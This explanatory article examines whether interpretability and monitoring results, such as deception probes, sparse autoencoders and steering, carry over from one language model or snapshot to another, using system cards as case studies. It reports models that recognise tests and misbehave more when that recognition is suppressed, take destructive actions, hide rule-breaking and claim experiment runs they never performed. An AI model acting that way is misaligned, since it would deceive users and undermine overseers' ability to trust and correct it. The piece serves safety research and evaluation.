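# Citing interpretability and monitoring research on one AI model as safety evidence for another

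## What does it mean to cite research done on a different model?

When an AI company releases a new language model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, the safety tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), hallucinations, alignment and how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. Some of the evidence in system cards comes from research into a model's internal computations, or into the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers do not always have the new model, so they may study an earlier version, a smaller research model or another company's model. A developer that cites their results for a new release is inferring that what they found in one model also holds for another.

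Citing research on one model as safety evidence for another means drawing an inference from a source model, which researchers studied, to a target model, which the safety claim is about. Scientists often draw inferences of this kind. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compares the situation to sampling, in which researchers study a few particular models to learn about a population that nobody could study whole. He defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which results extend from one instance to another.

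### How one model becomes the next

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. Developers save copies of the model during training, called snapshots, and eventually release one of them.

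Snapshots from a single training run can behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes tests of several snapshots, including "helpful-only" ones that lack the training against harmful behaviour. Some did better on tests of knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, others on tests of hacking or autonomy. A test score therefore applies to a particular snapshot, even within a single model.

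Developers can produce a successor model in several ways. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), that model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for the next version, describes it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for the architecture, training data and known limitations. Developers can also use distillation, training an existing model on reasoning from a stronger one. Outsiders often cannot tell which method a company used. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers pretraining and post-training but names no parent model, so the version number is the only hint of what the model inherited from Fable 5.

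Different product names don't always mean different models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next pair. A study of the weights therefore applies to both products in a pair, while a measurement of how many harmful requests get through the safeguards applies only to the product that has those safeguards.

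### Looking inside a model and reading its reasoning

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The questions "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" share most of their words but produce different activations, which a researcher can record and compare.

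A probe is a simple classifier that does the comparison automatically. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts of this sort, some safe and some unsafe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. To use the probe as an alarm, an operator picks a threshold *T* and flags every input whose score *s* reaches it. A good probe for harmful requests would flag the question about the person but not the one about the Python process.

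A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept, whereas a probe looks for one property chosen in advance. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that responds to false statements and made-up terms and makes output words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. They labelled it "Fake or suspicious content", which is their interpretation of the texts that activate it.

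Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them, so it can give evidence that the information a probe finds there affects behaviour. Anthropic subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario" to get a direction in activation space. The researchers then pushed the model away from that direction, and from others related to testing and fiction, while it worked through scenarios designed to tempt it. The model took no misaligned action in 100 scenarios without steering, but the rate rose to as much as 8 or 9% when the researchers suppressed some of the directions.

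Chain-of-thought monitoring needs no access to activations. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and a monitor, often a second language model, reads it for signs of trouble. In one test in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the experimenters add a hint to a science question, and the monitor has to predict whether the hint influenced the model. The monitor sees the reasoning but not the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior. Because the definition involves both a monitor and an agent, a result can change when a developer replaces either one.

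### One sentence, four claims

Suppose researchers train a deception probe on model A and set its threshold so that it flags 1% of honest answers, and at that threshold it flags 95% of deceptive ones. These numbers are plausible. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that missed 4% of deceptive responses on one dataset at a comparable setting. The company then releases model B with a system card that includes the sentence "Our probe research detects 95% of deceptive answers" and cites the work on A.

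Transfer means applying something from a source model to a target model, and the sentence leaves open what the company has transferred.

| What the company transfers | The sentence, written out in full |
|---|---|
| A method | We trained a new probe on model B, using the procedure that worked on model A. |
| A trained tool | We run model A's probe on model B without changing it, and it still tells deceptive answers from honest ones. |
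| A finding | Model B, like model A, has an internal signal that separates its deceptive answers from its honest ones. |
| A score | A probe on model B flags 95% of deceptive answers. |

The citation can mean that the method used on model A also works on model B. This reading assumes the least about how alike the two models are, because the company starts again with B's own activations. To support it, the company would have to train a probe on B and test it on answers from B that weren't used in training. The 95% result from model A is then only a reason to try the method on B.

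Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Sometimes the transcript is enough to label a statement, as when a tool reports an error and the model tells the user that everything worked. That label stays the same whichever model's activations are recorded, so the researchers could use one set of 163,016 transcripts to train separate probes on several models. Other labels depend on which model is speaking. The researchers also studied two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them had the goal and was lying. If the test set for model A contains answers like these, the company cannot reuse its labels for model B.

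In this case, the company reuses the **trained tool**, keeping *w*, *b* and *T* unchanged. Sometimes this is impossible because the two models' layers differ in size. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Even when the sizes match, there is no particular reason to expect two models trained from separate starting points to represent deception along the same direction.

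Findings are more likely to carry over to a successor made by further training, because it starts from its parent's weights, but the size of the change varies widely. Tsatsos compared activations for the same prompts using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists of activations point in exactly the same direction. Distilled models scored between 0.79 and 0.96 against the models they came from. Some checkpoints made by reinforcement learning had hardly changed, scoring 0.9998 or higher.

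To support the claim about the tool, the company would run the old probe on labelled answers from B and report how well its scores separate deceptive answers from honest ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

It also matters which model's activations the probe reads. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts from a Gemini model through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied its probes to GLM's activations. The misbehaviour was Gemini's, but the experiment gives no information about what happens inside Gemini.

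A company that cites the finding is claiming that B contains the same signal as the original model. This can be true even if the old probe doesn't work on B, since B may carry the signal along a different direction. A new probe that works on B would be evidence that the signal is there, and a steering experiment on B would help to show that the signal affects what B does. The company could also point to the same signal in many models with different architectures and training data, which would make the claim about B more plausible without testing it.

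"The same" also needs a definition. Trott distinguishes, among other things, components that have the same function from components at a similar depth in the network. A matching function is enough for many safety claims, but reusing a trained probe also requires a matching location.

Negative findings are harder to apply to another model. If researchers looked for a hidden goal in model A and found none, model B could still have one because it was trained differently. The company would need to search B and show that its search method works, for instance by using it to find a goal that researchers had planted in a test copy.

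The most demanding reading is that the score itself carries over to model B, because the 95% depends on the probe, the threshold, the model and the test answers. If every answer scores higher on B by the same amount, the ranking of answers and the AUROC stay the same, but more honest answers cross the threshold. If the honest scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to raise false alarms from 1% to about 15%. Detection would rise too, so a company that reported only its detection rate would appear to have improved the probe.

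Shire and Kim tested probes for harmful prompts by keeping each probe and its threshold fixed while they replaced the model. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate. The *AgentDecept* probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, yet it detected 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at a 1% false-alarm rate. To support the claim about the score, the company needs a detection rate measured on B's own answers, along with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

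### Which model did the researchers study?

A reader can also sort the evidence by the model it came from:

- **Target-matched evidence** comes from the released version of the target model, or a test has shown that it holds there.
- **Earlier-snapshot evidence** comes from an earlier snapshot of the model that the company later released.
- **Cross-model evidence** comes from a different model, such as a predecessor, a smaller research model or another developer's model.

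If the company trains a new probe on the released version of B, the result is target-matched evidence. If it trained the probe on a snapshot from halfway through B's post-training, the result is earlier-snapshot evidence. The analysis of internals in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card is also earlier-snapshot evidence, because Anthropic states that all the activations came from an early snapshot. The original 95% from model A is cross-model evidence about B.

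A bridging test can move evidence up a class. It is a small experiment on the target model that checks whether a result from a source model still holds, and it supports only claims about what it measures. For example, running A's probe on a few hundred labelled answers from B could make the claim about the tool target-matched, but it would not show whether B uses the signal that the probe detects.

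The classes record where evidence came from, not how strong it is. A lightly updated successor may resemble its predecessor more closely than a finished model resembles its own early snapshots, and a target-matched test can be small or unrealistic. Helpful-only versions are hard to classify because they share much of their training with the released model but lack the part that often matters most to a safety claim. For these versions, a plain description is more useful than a class label.

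The sentence in the system card is compatible with very different outcomes for someone who relies on it. A customer might use the probe to watch model B as it produces 100,000 answers a day, 100 of them deceptive. If the figures from model A hold for model B, the probe misses five deceptive answers a day and raises about 1,000 false alarms, which a team of reviewers might manage. If the false-alarm rate is 15%, the team would have about 15,000 false alarms a day to review. If the detection rate is as low as the 18.9% in *AgentDecept*, the probe would miss about 81 deceptive answers a day.

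A customer usually cannot check a probe alone, because doing so requires the model's activations, and for a closed model only the developer and those it gives access can record them. Knowing which model the researchers studied at least helps the customer decide what to ask next. If they studied the released version, the customer can ask how good the test was, and if they studied an earlier snapshot, what training came afterwards. If they studied a different model, the customer can ask why we should expect the two to be alike.

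## How do developers' release documents use interpretability research from other models?

In its release documents, Anthropic reuses methods from research on earlier models more often than it reuses the findings. To check whether a new Claude model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the company usually repeats an experiment from an earlier system card. When it relies on findings from something other than the released version, they more often come from early snapshots of the same model than from a different model. It does use evidence from other models, mainly to judge overall risk and decide which safeguards to apply.

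That picture comes from documents Anthropic published between September 2025 and September 2026. They include system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and two broader risk documents, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and the February 2026 *Risk Report*. They also include two posts for general readers, the launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The comparison covers passages that apply an established method to a new model's internals or argue from an earlier model or snapshot to a later one. These passages are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common any practice is. The comparison leaves out documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as those on Fable 5.2 and essays by company executives, so it does not show whether any of these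 contain similar passages.

In the table, "inhibition" means steering a model away from directions that researchers associate with recognising a test. The last column is a rough judgement of how much weaker the safety conclusion would be if the passage were wrong.

| Passage | Source model | Target model | What Anthropic transferred | Bridging test reported | Weight in the safety conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
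| Sonnet 4.5 card: sparse autoencoder | One post-training snapshot | Other snapshots | Trained tool | Yes | Some |
| Sonnet 4.5 card: features as predictors of behaviour | Earlier snapshot | Final model | Finding | No | Little |
| Sonnet 4.5 card: expectation about other models | Sonnet 4.5 | Other production models | Finding | No | None |
| Mythos Preview card: emotion and persona vectors | Models in earlier papers | Early versions of Mythos Preview | Method | Yes, new vectors | Little |
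| Mythos Preview card: where to read emotion probes | Model in an earlier paper | Mythos Preview | Finding | Partly | None (welfare chapter) |
| Mythos Preview card: inhibition | Opus 4.6 | Early version of Mythos Preview | Method | Yes, new experiment | Some |
| Mythos Preview card: results on internals | Early versions | Final version | Findings | Partly | Some |
| Opus 4.7 card: inhibition | Earlier Claude models | Opus 4.7 | Method | Yes, new experiment | Some |
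| Fable 5.1 card: review of internals | Opus 5 | Early snapshot of Fable 5.1 | Method | Yes, new analysis | Little |
| Fable 5.1 card: results of that review | Early snapshot | Final model | Findings | No | Little |
| Sabotage and February risk reports: "Experience with prior models" | Earlier Claude models | Opus 4.6 and other current models | Findings | Separate alignment assessment | Some |
| Opus 5 card: risk summary | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Risk judgement | Yes, comparisons | Much |
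| Fable 5.1 card: biological safeguards | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Safeguards | Yes, for capabilities | Much |
| Fable 5 launch post: alignment | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 (same weights) | Finding | Yes, in the card | Much |

Ten of these passages concern model internals. Six of the ten apply research on one model to another, and in four of those six, Anthropic reran the method on the new model.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: a tool shared between snapshots

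The Sonnet 4.5 card reports an examination of the model's internals before release, which Anthropic believed was the first for a frontier language model. During training, the model increasingly remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely act harmfully after making such remarks. Some of the good behaviour in Anthropic's tests might therefore have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested, and it might also have recognised some tests without saying so.

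To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of one snapshot from post-training. An SAE approximates each list of activations *x* as a sum of feature directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f*(*x*) is the strength of that feature on the current token, and *b* is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. When an SAE from one snapshot is used on another, the sum may no longer match *x*, or it may need many more active features to do so. Anthropic checked both the match and the number of active features on other snapshots and reported that they stayed stable, but gave no figures.

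This is a bridging test for a trained tool. It indicates that the SAE could still describe the activations, but not whether a particular feature kept its meaning. Checking that would require comparing the texts that activate the feature in each snapshot, or running a steering experiment in each.

The researchers then ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature grew the most on two of the test sets, one about research sabotage and one made up of synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so the model's remarks about tests cannot explain the increase. Activations on ordinary pretraining documents barely changed.

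The researchers steered the final model along 14 directions, 10 of them SAE features and 4 derived from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned a possible test in over 80% of the 100 honeypots, and the model took no misaligned actions. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such mentions significantly rarer. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5%, and the highest rate was the 8 or 9% already given. Steering equally hard along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, which makes it less likely that steering had simply damaged the model.

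These samples are small. If the scenarios are typical of their kind, 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 8 out of 100 with a rate of roughly 4 to 15%. The maximum is the highest of 14 attempts, so it describes the worst case the researchers found. The effect also varied between test sets. Misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few on 50 scenarios about research sabotage, but stayed at zero on the set about financial crimes.

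Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which allows an unusually direct comparison with the final model. The earlier snapshot was more sensitive to steering. It stopped remarking on tests when steered in almost any direction, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. The final model never reached that rate. If Anthropic had reported only the earlier snapshot, Sonnet 4.5 would have looked worse than it was. With another model, an earlier snapshot could make the final version look better than it is, because later training can also introduce problems.

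One analysis used only the earlier snapshot. The researchers wanted to test whether the features predicted misbehaviour without steering. They needed responses in which the model did not mention a test, and the final model produced too few. They therefore took 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, ten for each honeypot, and found that the features separated aligned from misaligned responses only slightly better than chance. Anthropic explained why it had used the earlier snapshot and described the result as weak, so there is little to object to.

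An older model can also serve as a yardstick. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 this way in a technique called logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If *z*₁ stands for the new model's scores and *z*₀ for the old model's, the exaggerated scores are:

*z* = *z*₁ + α(*z*₁ − *z*₀)

Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, −1 gives Sonnet 4, and 1 gives an exaggerated model that differs from Sonnet 4 twice as much as Sonnet 4.5 does. The exaggerated model pointed out tests more often, and often earlier in its response. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 treated a scenario as real, while the exaggerated model remarked that it seemed designed to apply pressure. The comparison depends on Sonnet 4, but the researchers ran both models, and their conclusion is about how Sonnet 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.

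In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic also wrote that it expected other Claude models and "other production LLMs" to show some sensitivity to evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. The card's steering experiments covered only snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, so they did not test whether the result held for other models. The case for releasing Sonnet 4.5 did not depend on this expectation, and later cards tested part of it.

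The card's safety conclusion rested on tests of behaviour, and Anthropic used the work on internals mostly to answer the objection that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised the tests. If that were true, suppressing the recognition should have removed the model's advantage over older models. Even in the most effective experiments, it misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 did without steering. This comparison is demanding for Sonnet 4.5, because the older models kept whatever awareness of tests they had. Anthropic also found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training, but warned that this search was "far from airtight".

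### Claude Mythos Preview: familiar methods on early versions

For the Claude Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, Anthropic's researchers had more tools, several from their own papers. They derived emotion vectors by contrasting the model's activations on stories whose characters felt particular emotions. They derived persona vectors in a similar way, by contrasting responses that a model gave while playing different personalities. Because they derived both kinds of vector afresh, they did not have to assume that frustration, for example, has the same direction in Mythos Preview as in the model from the original paper.

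They used the vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. They took transcripts of real coding sessions inside Anthropic, cut each off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a "perfectionist" or "cautious" persona had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, the positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

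Anthropic called the effect of the emotion vectors "somewhat unexpected". Someone who knew only the vectors' names might well have guessed that a calm model would be careful. A new experiment was therefore much more useful here than citing earlier work on emotions would have been.

The card does borrow one finding about emotions, though this doesn't support a claim that the model is safe. In the chapter on the model's possible welfare, Anthropic reads its emotion probes at the token just before the model's reply, because an earlier paper found that activations there predict the emotional content of what follows. Anthropic partly checked this on Mythos Preview and found that when the model described its own circumstances, the probe readings correlated with another model's ratings of the emotion in its answers. Anthropic also cautions that the probes respond to the emotions of any character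 in the text, including the user, and reflect the immediate context more than any lasting state.

Anthropic analysed the internals of "a variety of different early versions" of Mythos Preview, and warned that the behaviours in these analyses might not fully represent the final version. It repeated the warning beside several individual results. The version in the experiments on destructive actions had a more severe problem with such actions than the final one. The few rare cases in which the model broke a rule and then hid what it had done also came from earlier versions, and Anthropic had not seen such cover-ups in the final model.

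Studying a version that misbehaves more is useful because a rare failure gives researchers few examples. Such a version can help explain how a failure happens, but it is a poor guide to how often the released model will fail. To estimate that rate, the card relies mainly on behavioural tests, which used the final snapshot unless Anthropic stated otherwise.

Anthropic again trained its SAE on a single post-training snapshot, but unlike the Sonnet 4.5 card, the section on internals reports no test of how well the SAE fitted the other versions. Such a test would have been useful because the researchers also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

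Anthropic used another tool, the activation verbalizer, to estimate how often the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to describe a single activation in words. They warned that the descriptions can contain invented details, and gave more weight to concepts that came up repeatedly. In automated audits, where another model plays out test scenarios with the model under study, they found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, they found signs of evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

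The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. If two tools disagree about the same model, a figure such as 7.6% depends on the tool as well as the model. Developers could use that figure as a baseline in a later card only if they used the same tool in the same way.

For the inhibition experiment, Anthropic followed the general method of its Opus 4.6 card. It derived three directions by contrasting prompts about noticing a test, being under observation and behaving differently when unobserved. As a control, the researchers also steered with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the three test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception scores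 rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

Anthropic described these results as in line with those for previous models. The results therefore support the part of its earlier expectation that concerned other Claude models. The researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview and used a slightly different set of scenarios from the main audit. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

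### What happened as the methods became routine

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card. Its card reports that Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment on the new model with the same three contrasts. The effect on deception and on leaving out important information was slightly larger than in previous models, although Anthropic still considered it modest overall. A company that had cited only the Mythos Preview result would have missed this difference.

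By June, Anthropic was including an interpretability result in the executive summary of a card. It reports there that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while doing so, that it is crossing a line. The researchers had seen something similar in Mythos Preview, but the claim in the new card is based on analysis of Mythos 5 itself. The card's table of contents also lists another inhibition study and new measurements of how often the model reasons about being graded. The card's evaluations used final snapshots unless otherwise stated.

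The Fable 5.1 card, from September, has about 4 pages on internals, compared with 32 in the Mythos Preview card and 26 in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Anthropic refers to the Opus 5 card for the method. A Claude investigator reads transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, which, like the activation verbalizer, turns activations into text. The investigator looks for places where the model's internal state seems to differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

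In one transcript, a user wanted a better computer opponent for a browser game. The model could not run code in that session, but it reported that one of its two strategies had won decisively "in my runs". The autoencoder's text for those tokens described an invented experiment. In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and handled the situation well. The autoencoder's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned graders.

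Anthropic lists ten patterns of behaviour and concludes that they are consistent with earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment. This comparison covers the kinds of behaviour that appear. It cannot show whether they have become more or less frequent, because an investigator mostly read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

Two caveats are weaker in the Fable 5.1 card than in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic still discloses, in a parenthesis, that all the activations came from an early snapshot, but it no longer adds that the final model may behave differently. The section also does not repeat the warning that tools of this kind can invent details, although it cites a paper on the autoencoder and words its own interpretations cautiously. Readers who have not seen the earlier card may miss both points.

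The lack of a comparison with the final model probably has little effect on the safety conclusion. Anthropic presents the review as a check on the reliability of its alignment assessment, which relies more on an automated audit with about 4,100 investigations of the model's behaviour. The missing comparison would matter more if a future card gave this kind of review more weight.

### Safeguards and risk judgements that pass to a new model

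Anthropic states in the card's executive summary that it is deploying Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. These work mainly through classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. When a classifier detects one, the product sends the request to a less capable model.

The first of two arguments for keeping the safeguards is that the new model is about as dangerous as the old one, which Anthropic tested directly. Anthropic classifies a model as CB-1 if it could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and as CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. It treated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 and judged that neither had reached CB-2.

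Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multimodal virology test, and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Biology experts who had tried to misuse both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5. Across all its tests, Anthropic saw modest capability gains in the new model, but found that it still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2.

Much of this evidence came from an earlier snapshot. The experts generally used a helpful-only version, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can appear less capable than it is. Anthropic suspected that some weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement, were more pronounced in that version than in the final model. If so, the results would understate how dangerous the released model is. Anthropic said that the mismatch modestly reduced its confidence, but that it could readily observe similar weaknesses in the final model. It also ran its automated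 CB-2 tests on the final version.

Anthropic handles an early snapshot better here than in the same card's section on internals. It identifies the mismatch, gives the likely direction of the error, compares the two versions informally and adjusts its confidence. Anthropic is less careful in the summary a few pages earlier, where it states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. That is hard to reconcile with the later description.

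The second part of the case is that the classifiers work as well with the new model as they did with the old one. There is some reason to expect this of classifiers that judge users' requests, because they can work the same way whichever model answers. It is less certain for classifiers that judge outputs, because a new model may phrase dangerous information differently. The card's table of contents lists tests of the coverage and robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards, but no matching section for the biological ones.

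It is also unclear which version of the safeguards "the same" refers to in the Fable 5.1 card. Fable 5 launched in June with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, and Anthropic loosened them in August. Anthropic said at the time that it rewrote the rules that define harmful content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. Anthropic said in the announcement only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and gave no detection rate. A test of the June version would not show how well the August version works.

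Anthropic did not assume that every safeguard could carry over to Fable 5.1 unchanged. Because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity, the company chose a wider safety margin there and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. Reusing the biological safeguards is reasonable if the two models are about equally capable in biology, as the tests suggest. But that decision alone does not show how much dangerous material the safeguards stop when used with Fable 5.1.

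Developers can also base their risk assessment of one model on their assessment of another. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic starts from its assessment that Fable 5 posed a very low alignment risk, then argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and has no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic relies on a similar comparison in the Opus 4.8 card, where it concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

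If a stronger model is safe enough on risks that grow with capability, a weaker one should be too. This reasoning doesn't extend to alignment, because a less capable model can still be more inclined to deceive its users. The second half of the argument for Opus 5 therefore has to come from tests of Opus 5 itself.

The conclusion also depends on the original judgement about Fable 5. The Opus 5 card calls Fable 5's alignment risk "very low", while the executive summary of the Fable 5 card calls it "low". Anthropic distinguishes between the two terms. In its August risk report it moved its assessment from "very low" to "low", and in the Fable 5.1 card it presented the move as a change, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Such a change affects every later judgement that started from the old assessment. Anthropic can correct those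 judgements in its periodic risk reports, which cover all of its current models together.

The two earlier risk reports in the series, the one on Opus 4.6 and the February report, are more explicit about the role of older models. Both list "Experience with prior models" under the heading "Prior expectations", along with the incentives that training creates and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models. The alignment assessment follows as a separate claim. Readers can therefore see that experience with older models shaped what Anthropic expected before it tested the new one, and can ask how strong the case would be without that experience.

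### What the launch posts leave out

In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It infers that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and refers readers to the system card for the full assessment.

Because the two products share their weights, the inference is strong for the model itself. The card also goes further than the post by reporting separate audits of Fable 5 with its safeguards switched on.

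The documents differ mainly in their qualifications. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic mentions the reckless actions and the evidence that the model is aware of crossing a line. Anthropic also says that the model's awareness of tests is significant and not always visible in what it writes, and that its reasoning has become denser and harder to interpret. The post's paragraph on alignment includes none of this. Someone who read only the post would know how Mythos 5 had scored but not that it often recognised evaluations, which is one of the main reasons for caution about the score.

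The Fable 5.1 card shows why the safeguards complicate a claim based on identical weights. Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit with the classifiers active, in about 720 investigations per model. When a classifier intervened in Fable 5.1, an older and less aligned Opus model continued the conversation. This caused minor regressions on several measures, although the older model was also less able to give dangerous help. The alignment results for Mythos 5.1 alone therefore do not describe the parts of a Fable 5.1 conversation that the older model handles.

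## Do features and circuits found in one model exist in another?

Anthropic expected other production models to share Sonnet 4.5's sensitivity to evaluation awareness. That makes sense only if different models work in similar ways internally. Experiments suggest that they often do, especially for simple tasks such as tracking repeated words. But a matching feature can be in a different layer or along a different direction, and it can affect behaviour differently.

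### The universality hypothesis

A circuit is a small group of connected components that carries out a task inside a model. The universality hypothesis is that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020, in a passage that Trott quotes. If the strongest version were true, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate possibility, in which some lessons carry over between models and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

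Later work distinguishes strong universality, where models converge on the same components, from weak universality, where they share general principles but implement them differently. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers have not measured similarities between models systematically enough to decide between the two.

The answer may also depend on how the models differ. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ask separately about differences in training, size, architecture, and language or type of data. A new release can differ from its predecessor in several of these ways at once.

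### Five ways for two mechanisms to match

One of the best-understood circuits helps a model continue a pattern it has already seen. Suppose a text mentions "Harriet Vane" and, a page later, "Harriet" again. The model will probably predict "Vane" next. This prediction depends mainly on two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. A previous-token head records at "Vane" that the token before it was "Harriet". When "Harriet" appears again, an induction head finds the token with that record, "Vane", and makes the model more likely to predict it.

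Trott proposes five ways in which this circuit, if found in one model, could correspond to "the same" circuit in another. The last column of the table adds what each kind of match would be useful for.

| Correspondence | The two models match if | What the match is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that do the same job | Claiming that the mechanism exists in both |
| Development | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | Choosing which snapshots to study |
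| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Knowing where to look |
| Relation | The heads interact with other components in the same way | Finding the rest of a circuit from one part |
| Configuration | The heads occupy the same region of weight or activation space | Reusing a trained probe or steering direction |

Trott regards a match in function as the only one strictly necessary, and other kinds of match as extra evidence. He cites studies in which induction heads match across models in function, development, relation and relative position. The list does not include configuration, which matters most to a developer who wants to reuse a trained tool.

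He then tested development and position himself, using an even simpler component: a head that attends to the token immediately before the current one. For a sentence of *n* tokens, he scored each head by its average attention to the previous token:

*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

Here *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the head gives to token *j* when the model processes token *i*. Trott calculated these scores on ten English stories for the Pythia models, a family of open models built for research. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine seeds for each size. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, including the model's starting weights. He examined each of the 36 models at 16 points in training.

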